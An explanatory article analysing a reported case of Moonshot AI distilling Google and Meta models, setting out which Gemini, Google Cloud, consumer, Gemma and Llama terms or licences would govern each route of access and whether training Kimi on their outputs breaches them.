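# Google and Meta usage terms and Moonshot AI's reported distillation of their models

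## What Reuters reported about Moonshot, and which agreements it brings into play

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops Kimi, a family of large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to write answers, code and other material on request. Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded it in March 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*, and Yang, the chief executive, had previously worked at Google and Meta. Its investors include Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies. A funding round at the turn of 2026 valued it at US$4.3 billion, according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026).

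On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun training on answers from Google's and Meta's models. Both companies publish usage terms, some of which forbid using a model's answers to build a rival. Neither company applies the same terms to all its models, so whether Moonshot broke any depends on which models it used and how it accessed them, which Reuters did not report.

### Distillation, and two ways to reach a model

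Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Suppose a developer asks a strong model how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. The model answers that two hours bring the clock to 16:10, that 35 minutes remain, and that the journey therefore takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The developer saves the prompt and answer as a pair. The weaker model is then given the prompt and trained to predict the saved answer piece by piece. When it gives the correct next piece a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. A single pair has almost no effect, but training on millions of them, covering mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, can transfer much of the stronger model's skill.

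For a prompt $x$ and a saved answer made of pieces $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training lowers $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, where $p$ is the probability that the weaker model assigns. The stronger model contributes only the text it wrote. A developer therefore needs only its output, the usual term for the text, code or other content that a model returns, and no access to its inner workings.

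Distillation is attractive because it can cut the money and computing power needed to build a new model, as Abdullahi (2026) explains in *Moonshot AI Reportedly Uses Google and Meta Outputs*. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones without objection, but disputes arise when the stronger model belongs to another company that has forbidden it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic competitors (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). This finding makes the later story about Moonshot easier to believe, but it is not evidence that Moonshot used any particular model from Google or Meta.

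A developer can get outputs through an API, which lets software send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. The owner can therefore log each request, charge for it and close the account. Leading American companies chose this closed approach early, as DW describes, and earn money from it through subscriptions, business contracts and fees per token (a word or a fragment of one).

The alternative is a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model has learned. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) describes them as files that let outside developers run and modify the model on their own systems. The company that made the model doesn't see the prompts or outputs when developers run it this way.

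Moonshot's Kimi K3 went through both stages in July 2026. At launch, Moonshot promised to release the weights on 27 July, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that until then outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. For about eleven days, developers who wanted K3's answers had to use a service that Moonshot controlled and pay roughly $12 per million tokens. After that, anyone with enough hardware could generate K3 outputs without Moonshot knowing.

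Google and Meta each have both open-weight and closed models. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Meta helped make open weights popular when it released Llama in 2023, while Google offers a family of open-weight models but keeps its most capable systems as controlled services.

The legal documents follow the same division. Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a model that its owner runs. They regulate the customer's conduct for as long as the customer uses the service, and a provider that suspects a breach can cut off access. A licence comes with downloaded weights and sets the conditions for using them, but the owner cannot shut off the model if a user ignores those conditions. Kimi's licence, according to systems-analysis.ru, allows commercial use and modification, but a company whose Kimi-based product passes 100 million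 monthly users or US$20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the Kimi model's name. Moonshot thus asks its larger users for credit in the product's name or on the product itself, much as Meta does of people who train on Llama.

### What the source told Reuters

The Reuters article, which The Business Times in Singapore published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), is mainly about delays at two Chinese companies, Moonshot and its rival Z.ai. It draws on several anonymous sources, two of whom told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its November date for a new flagship model. Although the headline refers to "sources", the claim about Google and Meta rests on one person, whom Abdullahi describes as familiar with Moonshot's operations.

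*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of that person's account. According to the person, Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies whose models it had reportedly relied on, had made their outputs harder to collect and slowed its work. The person also said that the latest releases from Google and Meta had made those companies' models attractive substitutes. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) relays this last point in nearly the same words. The matching wording helps establish that Reuters wrote "latest releases", a phrase that turns out to matter a great deal, but it doesn't independently confirm the account, because both writers are retelling the same Reuters article.

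The account is plausible, but the published reports included no document, log or sample of training data to support it. A company that had depended on one supply of training data and lost much of it would look for another, starting with the strongest models it could still use. Even if Moonshot had that motive, the source could be wrong about the details, or Moonshot could have run a small trial that an insider mistook for a change of policy.

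Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Abdullahi reported the same four days later, and coverage up to 30 November contains no confirmation or denial from any of them. I would not read much into this, because Google and Meta may have needed time to search their records, and Moonshot had little to gain from a quick answer.

### Moonshot's denial in July

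Moonshot has addressed distillation before, though not this allegation. In July 2026, a White House official accused it of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media the same month that K3's performance did not come from distillation, and credited original improvements to the underlying architecture.

*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (胡, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites Moonshot's technical report on two changes to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the pieces before it. One is a hybrid form of linear attention, a design whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of its length. The other, which Moonshot calls attention residuals, changes how information passes between the model's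 layers. The piece says that these and other changes made K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside Moonshot also objected to the American accusation at the time, pointing to a lack of evidence.

None of this settles whether Moonshot trained on other companies' outputs. A developer can invent a new architecture, which is the design of the network, and still use distillation by training that network partly on answers from another company's model. Moonshot denied only that distillation explains how well K3 performs, which doesn't rule out some distillation that made little difference.

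An Bo, who heads the AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, made a similar distinction in September. 冯 (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*, quotes An as arguing that, whether or not the Chinese companies had used American models, public evidence did not support the claim that distillation was the core of their work. That may well be right, but it would help Moonshot much less in an argument about contracts than in one about who deserves credit for Kimi, because a term that forbids training a competitor on a model's outputs applies however little the competitor gained from the training.

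The July statement also could not have been a response to the November claim, which was about different models. K3 was already out, and Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta later.

### What Reuters left out

The largest gap in the Reuters report is which Google and Meta models were involved. The Taiwanese newspaper account 自由時報's *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026) states that Reuters did not disclose the versions. Reuters named neither Gemini, Google's main family of closed models, nor Llama. Readers are likely to assume both were involved because they are the best known.

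That guess is probably wrong for Meta. The source spoke of the latest releases, and Meta's latest are Muse models, a newer family than Llama. A company seeking a replacement for the best OpenAI and Anthropic models would also have more reason to want Muse. The legal starting point depends on which family was used. Since version 3.1, the Llama licence has allowed developers to train other models on Llama outputs if they meet a condition about the new model's name, whereas the terms for Meta's Muse API forbid training competing models.

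Gemini is a safer guess for Google, since Google keeps its strongest systems behind its own services. American security agencies had also listed Gemini in a September notice about distillation by six Chinese companies, including Moonshot. China's commerce ministry rejected the notice as baseless. As 冯 gives it, the list does not show which company distilled which model, and it includes no Meta model. Google's open-weight models are also possible, but less likely.

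Reuters also did not report how Moonshot accessed the models. It could have opened an API account in its own name, or worked through an affiliate, a contractor or a reseller (a business that passes customers' requests to another company's model). It could also have downloaded weights and run them on rented machines, or trained on outputs that other people had already collected. If Moonshot opened the account itself, it accepted the provider's terms directly, but for the other routes it is necessary to establish who agreed to which terms, and with whom.

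When Anthropic accused Moonshot in September, it cited more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Constantin. The November report gives no such figure for Google or Meta. Even a few exchanges could breach a flat prohibition, but the scale would affect how easily Google or Meta could detect the activity and how much harm either could plausibly show.

### Which Kimi models could be affected

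Reuters did not identify the Kimi model that Moonshot trained on these outputs, or say when the training began. The release dates narrow the possibilities somewhat. According to 陳, Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November.

K3 is an unlikely candidate because it preceded the report by four months. K3.1 Pro is harder to exclude, since "has begun" could cover work that started in September or October. However, Reuters had already reported that K3.1 Pro benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). If both reports are accurate, the simplest order of events is that Moonshot used OpenAI's outputs for K3.1 Pro, found them harder to get, and turned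 to Google and Meta for later work. Moonshot could instead have used all three companies' outputs for K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot's next major model is Kimi K4, though smaller updates may come first. If Moonshot keeps releasing major models every six months, the next would come around January 2027. Reuters's sources expected K4 to slip to about mid-2027 if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, a risk that a US rule of 19 November had increased. Developers gather training data well before release, so K4 is the model most exposed to the allegation.

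If K4 is the model in question, outsiders have no finished product to examine yet. The naming condition in the Llama licence applies to models that a developer releases, so Moonshot could not yet have broken it with an unreleased K4. But in November it could already have broken a term that forbids the training itself.

### Which document governs which case

The table sets out the main possibilities. Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. If Moonshot used an API through a reseller, its contract may be with the reseller, and the provider's terms bind Moonshot directly only if it accepted them too.

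| Model used | Route of access | Governing document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's API or cloud service | Google's terms of service for that product |
| Gemma | Downloaded weights | The licence for that version of Gemma |
| Llama | Downloaded weights | Meta's licence for that version of Llama |
| Llama | Another company's API | The host's terms of service, alongside Meta's licence |
| Muse | Meta's API | Meta's API terms of service |
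| Gemini or Muse | A reseller | The reseller's contract, plus any Google or Meta terms that Moonshot accepted |

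## Whether training on Gemini outputs breaks Google's terms

If Moonshot sent requests to the Gemini API to train Kimi on the answers, it almost certainly broke Google's terms. The case is weaker if Moonshot trained on answers it had collected for another purpose, and weaker still if it got them from someone else. If it used Google's open-weight Gemma models, it may not have broken the terms. Reuters did not report which Google model was involved or how Moonshot got the outputs, so all of these remain possible.

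### What the Gemini API terms forbid

To use the Gemini API or Google AI Studio, the website where developers try out Gemini models, a developer must accept both the general Google APIs Terms of Service and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). The additional terms took effect on 23 March 2026 and contain the rules most relevant here.

The main term at issue is a competing-model clause, which bars using a service or its outputs to develop a rival. Google's version forbids customers to "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services", and gives the Gemini API and Google AI Studio as examples.

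The clause is narrower than a ban on training. A bank could have Gemini sort 50,000 customer complaints by subject and then train a small model to sort new ones. Nobody would buy that model instead of Gemini, so the bank would probably be within the rules. The clause also covers more than distillation. An engineer who used Gemini to find a bug in Kimi's training code would be using the service to develop a competing model, even if Kimi was never trained on Gemini's answers. The model doesn't have to belong to the customer, either. A contractor that collects Gemini answers for Moonshot is using Google's service to develop Kimi.

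Google's terms also include an extraction clause, which forbids customers from trying to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate" any part of the service. Google counts the underlying models and data as parts, and gives parameter weights as an example. Ordinary distillation uses only a model's answers and does not copy its weights. Google could reply that a model trained to answer like Gemini replicates it in the way that customers care about. That is arguable, but the example of weights suggests that the clause is about copying the model itself. On Google's reading, the clause would also forbid most of what the competing-model clause next to it forbids.

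The extraction clause would matter more if Moonshot had tried to extract Gemini's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer, which providers often hide or summarise. Constantin reports that OpenAI has said users linked to Moonshot tried to extract its models' reasoning, but reports no such accusation about Gemini.

Customers may also use the API only "within an available region". Google's list of available regions includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. A Moonshot employee who called the API from the company's Beijing offices would break the region limit, whatever the answers were for. This breach is the simplest to describe because it doesn't depend on what counts as competition.

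However, the limit concerns where the customer uses the service, so a Chinese-owned company can comply with it. A Moonshot affiliate whose staff worked in Singapore, for example, would be in an available region. Moonshot also rents computing power abroad to train its models and, as Constantin reports, has been trying to rent more in Europe. The case is harder if an engineer in Beijing instructs a rented machine in Germany to send requests to Gemini, because Google receives the requests from an available region but the person making them is outside one. The additional terms do not specify which location counts. Google could argue that the engineer's location counts because the rented machine only carries out the engineer's instructions. That is probably the better argument, but Moonshot could dispute it.

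Google tells customers that it "won't claim ownership" of the content they generate, but it reserves the right to generate the same or similar content for others. This is of limited help to Moonshot, because a customer can own Gemini's answers, to the extent that anyone does, and still have promised not to use Gemini to build a competitor.

### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

Google began with a much wider ban. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), dated 14 March, forbade using the services it covered "to develop machine learning models or related technology". The bank with its complaint sorter would have broken that rule.

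This ban and the present API clause come from different documents, so the clause is not a softened form of the ban. Google kept the full ban in a later version of its generative AI terms. The API had separate terms almost from the start. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* (2025) lists fifteen past versions of them, the first dated 10 May 2023. So Google has had a stricter rule for some products and a looser one for developers, who often want to train models of their own.

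The looser rule was in place by 20 March 2024, when Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developing models that "compete with Gemini API or Google AI Studio". On 2 May 2024, Google replaced those two names with "the Services" and kept them as examples. The Services also include any other Google developer product that adopts the same terms, so the change slightly widened the range of products a new model might compete with. It makes no difference to Kimi, whose obvious rival is the Gemini API. The 2 May version also included Google's statement that it won't claim ownership of generated content.

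Google issued another version twelve days later, on 14 May 2024, which removed a sentence that had forbidden customers to use Gemini to power another API. That deletion matters for resellers, discussed below. The extraction clause in the 2024 versions quoted here covered attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models. By 20 May 2025, Google had extended it to reverse engineering and to any component of the service, including data.

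None of the changes Google made to its terms in June 2026 bears on Moonshot. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that archives companies' terms and compares the versions, lists a change to the Gemini API page on 23 June, but Google had only replaced a product notice about its Deep Research feature with one announcing that another product, the Interactions API, was generally available. ConductAtlas logged two more new product notices, for Gemini 3.7 Flash on 27 August and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3 September. Its copy of the page from 14 October was still dated 23 March 2026. Google's separate cloud terms did change on 1 June, but Google Cloud's own log shows that the amendment concerned a definition used in billing.

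The competing-model clause in force in November 2026 has the same wording as the May 2024 version, so Moonshot could not easily argue that the rules had changed while it was working. It would also gain little by showing that it had collected the answers a year earlier.

### Whether Kimi competes with the Gemini API

Google does not define "compete" in the additional terms. In ordinary commercial use, two products compete when customers can choose one instead of the other. By that standard, Kimi clearly competes with Gemini. Moonshot and Google both sell their models' answers by the token through their own APIs, so a company building a coding assistant can pay for Kimi instead of Gemini.

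Google has also used "compete" in this commercial sense when referring to its own products. In a 2021 copy of the base API terms, customers acknowledge that Google might develop products or services that "may compete" with theirs (Google, 2021). That clause doesn't suggest a technical test, such as whether two models have similar designs or scores, and a cheaper, somewhat weaker model can take customers from a better one.

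Publishing Kimi's weights does not stop it from competing with Gemini either. A company that runs Kimi on its own hardware may have considered Gemini first, and it pays Google nothing. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Google sells the Gemini API in the United States, where those developers work.

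Google's clause has no territorial limit, and Moonshot set a dollar price for Kimi K3's answers and published weights that developers abroad can download. These facts undercut the defence that Moonshot's sales in China take no customers from Google because Google does not offer the Gemini API in mainland China. That defence might succeed if Kimi were available only in China.

Google forbids using its service to develop a competing model, and a company decides what it is building long before release, so the ban seems to cover models still in training. Moonshot could argue that such a model does not yet compete with anything, and Kimi K4, the model most exposed to the allegation, is not on sale. That reading seems unlikely, because a customer could then train on Gemini's answers for a year without breaking the terms until the day of release.

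Moonshot would have a better case if the model were purely experimental. Its researchers might train a small model on Gemini answers to test whether the method worked, write up the results and delete the model, so nobody could buy it. But if they then used the results to design K4's training, Google could say that its service had helped to develop K4. The source also told Reuters that Moonshot was looking for substitutes for the models it had relied on, which sounds like more than an experiment.

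A general model sold to developers through an API is about as close to Google's own examples as a product can get. The meaning of "compete" is less certain for products less like those examples. If a start-up trains a customer-service model on Gemini answers and rents it to shops, it is selling something a shop could also build with the Gemini API, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether that breaks the clause.

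### Answers collected earlier, or by someone else

Moonshot's best argument relies on the words "use the Services". The clause restricts what customers do with Google's service and doesn't mention what anyone later does with the outputs. By the time training starts, the outputs are files on Moonshot's computers, and Google has said it won't claim to own them.

Google does restrict some outputs directly. The same API terms bar customers from using answers from Grounding with Google Search, a feature that lets Gemini draw on search results, to "train on, or otherwise learn from", or letting any third party do so. Google's consumer terms, covered below, also restrict the use of AI-generated content to develop models. A court could conclude from these restrictions that Google chose not to limit what customers do with ordinary API answers after receiving them. Courts also often read unclear standard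 terms against the company that wrote them.

The reply is strong where Moonshot collected the answers in order to train on them. Distillation has two steps, collecting and training, which may happen weeks apart and on different machines. In the first step, the developer is using the service to develop a model. If the clause stopped applying once the answers arrived, it would not cover the most obvious way to develop a competitor with a text generator.

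The grounding rule also supports Moonshot less than it first appears to. It forbids training any model on grounded answers, including the bank's complaint sorter, while the general clause covers only competitors. Google needed separate wording for the wider ban, so that wording does not show that Google meant to permit distillation everywhere else. If Moonshot did use grounded answers, it would have broken the rule whether or not Kimi is a competitor.

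The remaining argument concerns answers collected for a different reason. Suppose Moonshot's support staff had used Gemini to translate customers' messages, and an engineer later noticed that the translations would make good training data. The staff were not using Gemini to develop a model when they made those requests. Moonshot might well win on those facts, because Google would have to stretch the word "use" to cover everything a customer does with the results. This scenario is not very likely, though, since a company seeking to replace a large supply of training data would hardly find enough in its old translations.

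Google's case against Moonshot is harder if someone else made the requests. If Moonshot hired a contractor to collect Gemini answers for Kimi, the contractor broke the competing-model clause, but Google would have to connect Moonshot to the contractor's agreement. If a university researcher published 100,000 Gemini answers for a study of bias and Moonshot downloaded them, Moonshot did not use Google's service, and the researcher did not collect the answers to build a competing model.

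Google makes customers responsible for how they use generated content and "for the use of that content by anyone you share it with". This gives Google a complaint against the researcher, who accepted the terms, but Moonshot made no such promise. Whether a company that never accepted the terms can still be liable depends on contract law and related areas of law rather than on Google's wording.

A public dataset would thus be Moonshot's safest option, but it fits the Reuters account poorly. Reuters' source linked the change to the latest models from Google and Meta, and published collections of answers tend to lag behind new models. If the account is right, somebody was probably making new requests to those models.

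### Google Cloud

Companies can also use Gemini through Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Customers who use it directly have a different contract. Google states in the Gemini API terms that those terms do not govern direct use of Google Cloud services.

Mainland China is not on Google's list of regions for the Gemini API, but this does not prove that Moonshot had no permitted way to use Gemini. Google tells developers outside the listed countries to try the Gemini API in Vertex AI, though Google Cloud might not accept a customer in Beijing.

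An early version of Google's cloud terms would have suited Google better than the API clause does. In 2023, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbade customers to "use Generated Output to develop models that compete with the Google Cloud Platform". The ban applied to the output itself, so a customer could not avoid it by saying that it had collected the answers for another purpose. It also named Google Cloud as a whole, which sells access to models among many other things, so a model sold through an API would probably have competed with it.

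But those terms covered preview products, which Google offers before general release, so they can't settle whether use in late 2026 broke the rules. For generally available models, the contract includes Google Cloud's Service Specific Terms. Google revises these often, and the version in force when Moonshot made its requests would apply. If that version restricts the use of outputs, as the 2023 preview terms did, training Kimi on Gemini's answers would breach the cloud agreement. If it restricts only the use of the service, the arguments about purpose would apply again.

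Google's preview terms may also apply, because the Reuters source spoke of Google's latest releases, which may have included preview models. Under later preview terms, Google Cloud customers may use preview AI products only for evaluation and testing, unless Google gives written permission for more. Customers may not use the products for commercial purposes or disclose the outputs to a third party. Training a commercial version of Kimi goes well beyond testing, and Google would not need to show competition to establish a breach. Giving the outputs to an outside data company for cleaning would be a second breach.

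In April 2026, Google Cloud exempted several Gemini 3 and 3.1 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the preview terms' testing-only limits when customers used the models through the Agent Platform API. Whether Moonshot complied with those limits could therefore depend on which Gemini model it used.

### The consumer Gemini app

The rule is strictest for ordinary users. According to Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms*, the company's developer API products and most of its paid business products have their own terms. Google's general Terms of Service cover most of the rest, including the consumer Gemini app.

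The version of Google's terms that took effect on 30 July 2026 forbids "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models" (Google, 2026). The ban applies to the content itself, whether or not the resulting model competes with anything. If Moonshot staff copied answers from the Gemini app and trained Kimi on them, that would clearly breach the terms, regardless of why they first asked the questions.

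Large-scale collection of answers through the app would probably break other rules too. Google forbids fake accounts and "hiding or misrepresenting who you are" in order to violate the terms. A company that spread its requests over hundreds of invented users, so that no single account looked unusual, could break both rules before it trained a model.

It is less clear who would have broken the terms. Google treats anyone who uses its services, signed in or not, as having agreed to them, but for use on behalf of a business it requires an authorised representative to agree. An engineer acting on instructions might be that representative, while one who used a personal account without telling anyone might bind only himself, though Moonshot would have trouble distancing itself from data it went on to use.

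The consumer ban does not seem to cover API answers. Google could argue that it does, because the ban covers content from "our services" in general, and Moonshot's staff have presumably used some ordinary Google service, such as Search. But Google gives its developer products separate terms, and a service's own terms govern where they conflict with the general ones. The API terms allow customers to develop non-competing models and the general terms forbid it, so Google can hardly apply both to the same answer.

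### Access through a reseller

A reseller of Gemini must itself accept Google's terms. Until May 2024, the additional terms banned powering another API, and many resellers would have breached that ban with their first request. The ban has since been removed, but resellers must also obey the prohibitions in the base API terms.

A reseller that served Moonshot in Beijing would also break Google's region limit, which requires customers to make their applications available only to users in available regions. The reseller is also responsible for how recipients use the answers it shares. If it knew that Moonshot wanted the answers for training, Google could also claim that the reseller itself had used Gemini to help develop a competing model. That claim is much weaker if the reseller did not know, because its own purpose was only to sell access.

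Whether Moonshot broke a contract depends on what it signed with the reseller. If that contract included Google's restriction, Moonshot breached it. If not, Moonshot may not have breached any contract, and Google's clearest complaint would be against the reseller for selling access without the restriction.

Google Cloud's Service Specific Terms of December 2025 (Google Cloud, 2025) cover customers who buy through an authorised reseller but also have a direct agreement with Google. These customers pay the reseller, so Google's payment terms do not apply, but the rest of the agreement generally does. If Moonshot bought access this way, it would owe its duties directly to Google. If the customer has no such agreement, the reseller takes on the duties that the terms place on the "Customer". An invoice from a reseller therefore does not show whether Moonshot had an agreement with Google.

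### Gemma

If Moonshot downloaded Gemma and ran it itself, it would not be using the Gemini API, so neither the competing-model clause nor the region list would apply. Moonshot would have to follow the licence for the release it downloaded, and a developer can change the licence from one release to the next.

If that release came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, training Kimi on Gemma's answers would not be a breach. Apache 2.0 sets conditions for passing on the licensed material, such as keeping its notices, but does not restrict what people do with text that a model produces. If Google had used its own licence instead, the answer would depend on whether that licence forbids training competitors, and whether it treats a model trained on Gemma's answers as a derivative of Gemma. If it does treat such a model as a derivative, Google's conditions could also apply to Kimi, and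 Moonshot might break them only when it released Kimi without meeting them.

These rules apply to Gemma because Moonshot has the weights, not because Google publishes them. If Moonshot instead sent requests to a copy of Gemma that Google ran behind the Gemini API, the API terms would apply to Gemma's answers as they do to Gemini's, because Moonshot would be using Google's service.

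## Whether training on Llama outputs breaks Meta's licence

Moonshot could train Kimi on answers from Llama 3.1 or any later Llama without breaking Meta's licence, but it would break the licence if it released the trained model under a name that doesn't begin with "Llama". The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibit the training itself. But Llama was probably not the Meta model that Moonshot used.

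Because Llama's weights are open, the main document is a licence rather than terms of service. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), anyone who uses any part of the model agrees to the terms, even without clicking a button to accept them. If Moonshot ran Llama 4 on its own machines, it could not easily claim that it had never accepted them. Meta grants the rights worldwide, with no list of available regions like Google's, and the licence has no clause against building competing models, so a company in Beijing may use Llama 4 to build a rival to Meta's own models.

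Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also run Llama for their customers, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* warns that these hosts may add their own terms. Meta's API also has separate terms.

### How the licence changed between Llama 2 and Llama 4

| Version | Released | Training another language model on its outputs | How the new model's name must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Forbidden | No rule |
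| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Forbidden | "Llama 3", if the developer built the model from Llama 3 itself |
| Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | July to December 2024 | Allowed | "Llama" |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Allowed | "Llama" |

Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* forbade developers to use the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and works derived from it. Meta (2024) repeated the ban for Llama 3 and added a naming rule for people who modified Llama 3 itself, which the exception allowed. The naming rule did not mention outputs.

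Three months later Meta released Llama 3.1 and dropped the ban. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows the change by marking up the new text against the old. Developers could now train any model on Llama's outputs, but Meta extended the naming rule to those models and shortened the required word to "Llama". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same wording on this point as the Llama 4 licence.

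The permission does not cover older models, because each version has its own licence. Meta edited the Llama 3 licence on 13 August 2026, but the only changes ConductAtlas recorded were new web addresses for the documentation, the downloads and the use policy. Meta still tells developers in its FAQ that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restrict training on outputs. The FAQ applies the restriction to any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", whereas the licences mention only large language models. That difference could matter to someone training an image classifier, but it doesn't affect Kimi, which is a large language model.

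### What the naming condition requires

The naming condition in section 1(b)(i) of the Llama 4 licence applies to a developer who uses the Llama Materials (the model, its code and its documentation) "or any outputs or results" of them to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model". If that model is "distributed or made available", its name must begin with "Llama".

Meta's FAQ accepts that a company may distil Llama into a separate model, and gives an example very close to the Moonshot case. A developer needs more data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. It uses Llama 3.1-405B to generate a synthetic dataset, trains its own model on that data, and releases the model as "Llama Xxxx". Meta says that this complies with the licence.

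The same part of the licence also requires anyone who distributes Llama, or a product that contains it, to prominently display the words "Built with Llama" and supply a copy of the licence. A model trained only on Llama's answers contains none of Llama's weights, and Meta's FAQ confirms that such a model must carry the Llama name but need not display the notice. In Llama 3.1, Meta narrowed the notice requirement from products that use Llama to products that contain it, a change that Mitchell describes as tightening the language. Under the older wording, Meta could have argued that a model trained with Llama's help "uses" it.

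The naming condition sets no minimum amount of Llama output. Suppose Moonshot generated all its training data with its own models, but used Llama 4 to grade 10,000 draft answers and kept only those with high grades. The grades would be Llama outputs that Moonshot used to improve Kimi. On a plain reading, the released model would need the Llama name, even though Kimi never trained on a sentence that Llama wrote.

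The naming condition applies only once Moonshot releases the model outside the company, so it could train models on Llama's outputs for internal use without naming them after Llama. Publishing the weights clearly counts as release. Selling access through an API probably does too, since "made available" must cover something that "distributed" does not. Moonshot could point out that Meta's FAQ mentions only distribution, but the licence is the document it agreed to.

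The case is harder if Moonshot trains an internal model on Llama's answers, never releases it, and then trains Kimi on that model's answers. Moonshot could argue that Kimi learned from Moonshot's own model, not from Llama. Meta could reply that the internal model's answers are "results" of Llama, since "results" must cover something more than "outputs". Meta's reading fits the purpose of the condition better, because otherwise a developer could avoid crediting Llama by training an intermediate model. But that reading has no obvious limit, since almost any later Kimi model would derive partly from the internal one. Neither the licence nor the FAQ settles this.

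### A Kimi model trained on Llama 4

Suppose Moonshot downloads Llama 4 in December 2026 and uses it to generate two million solutions to mathematics problems. It trains Kimi K4 on them in the spring. On 1 June 2027 it opens K4 to paying customers through its API, and on 12 June it publishes the weights, after about the same gap as for K3.

Moonshot does not breach the naming condition in December or in the spring. The breach begins on 1 June, when Moonshot offers customers a model called "Kimi K4" that was trained partly on Llama's outputs. If a court read "made available" more narrowly, the breach would begin on 12 June.

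Moonshot could stop the breach by renaming the model "Llama Kimi K4". The licence requires the model's name to begin with "Llama", so "Kimi K4 Llama" would not comply, nor would an acknowledgement in the technical report. Moonshot would not need separate permission to use Meta's trademark, since the licence grants it for this purpose. It could keep Kimi as the name of its chat app, because the condition covers only the model's name.

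Renaming the model would not undo the breach between 1 June and the day of the change. The licence gives no grace period, and people who had already downloaded the weights might keep sharing them under the old name. Deleting the two million solutions after training would not help either. Moonshot would have to retrain K4 without them or ask Meta for an exception. In its FAQ, Meta invites organisations to write in if the licence prohibits their plans, and says it will consider requests case by case.

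Complying with the naming condition would take little work, but Moonshot might find it embarrassing after its July statement about K3. Customers would see from a name like "Llama Kimi K4" that an American company's model had helped to train Moonshot's flagship. Moonshot therefore has some reason to ignore the condition, but at least as much reason to distil a different model.

The example assumes that Moonshot ran Llama itself. If it instead downloaded a public collection of Llama answers, it may never have accepted the licence, because a user accepts by using the Llama Materials, and Meta lists outputs separately from those. The condition would bind whoever generated the answers, but that person would not be releasing Kimi. A contractor that ran Llama on Moonshot's instructions, however, might have bound Moonshot as well as itself, because the licence lets a party accept on behalf of another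 if it has the authority to do so.

### The same model trained on Llama 3

If Llama 3 wrote the two million solutions, Moonshot broke the licence when it used them to improve K4 in the spring, whether or not it ever releases K4. Calling the model "Llama Kimi K4" would not change this, because the Llama 3 licence does not permit training on Llama's outputs in return for credit.

Moonshot might invoke the exception for Llama 3 and works derived from it. That exception clearly covers a developer who downloads Llama 3 and trains it further. K4 would qualify only if training a separate network on Llama 3's answers made that network a derivative of Llama 3. Meta weakens that argument in its FAQ, where it treats a model trained on synthetic data as one that may not be based on Llama.

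The word "improve" leaves a small loophole. If Moonshot trained a test model on Llama 3's answers and the model got no better, Moonshot could argue that it had improved nothing. A court might well accept that argument for a failed experiment, but it would be an odd one to make about data that Moonshot kept using to train its flagship model.

To remedy the breach, Moonshot would have to either return to a copy of K4 saved before it was trained on the solutions and continue without them, or get Meta's permission, though neither would undo the original breach.

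Few developers would choose Llama 3 for new work in late 2026, so the more realistic danger is an old dataset. Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 three months apart, and a text file of answers may not record which model generated them. A company with poor records could believe it only had to include "Llama" in its model's name when it had no right to train on the data.

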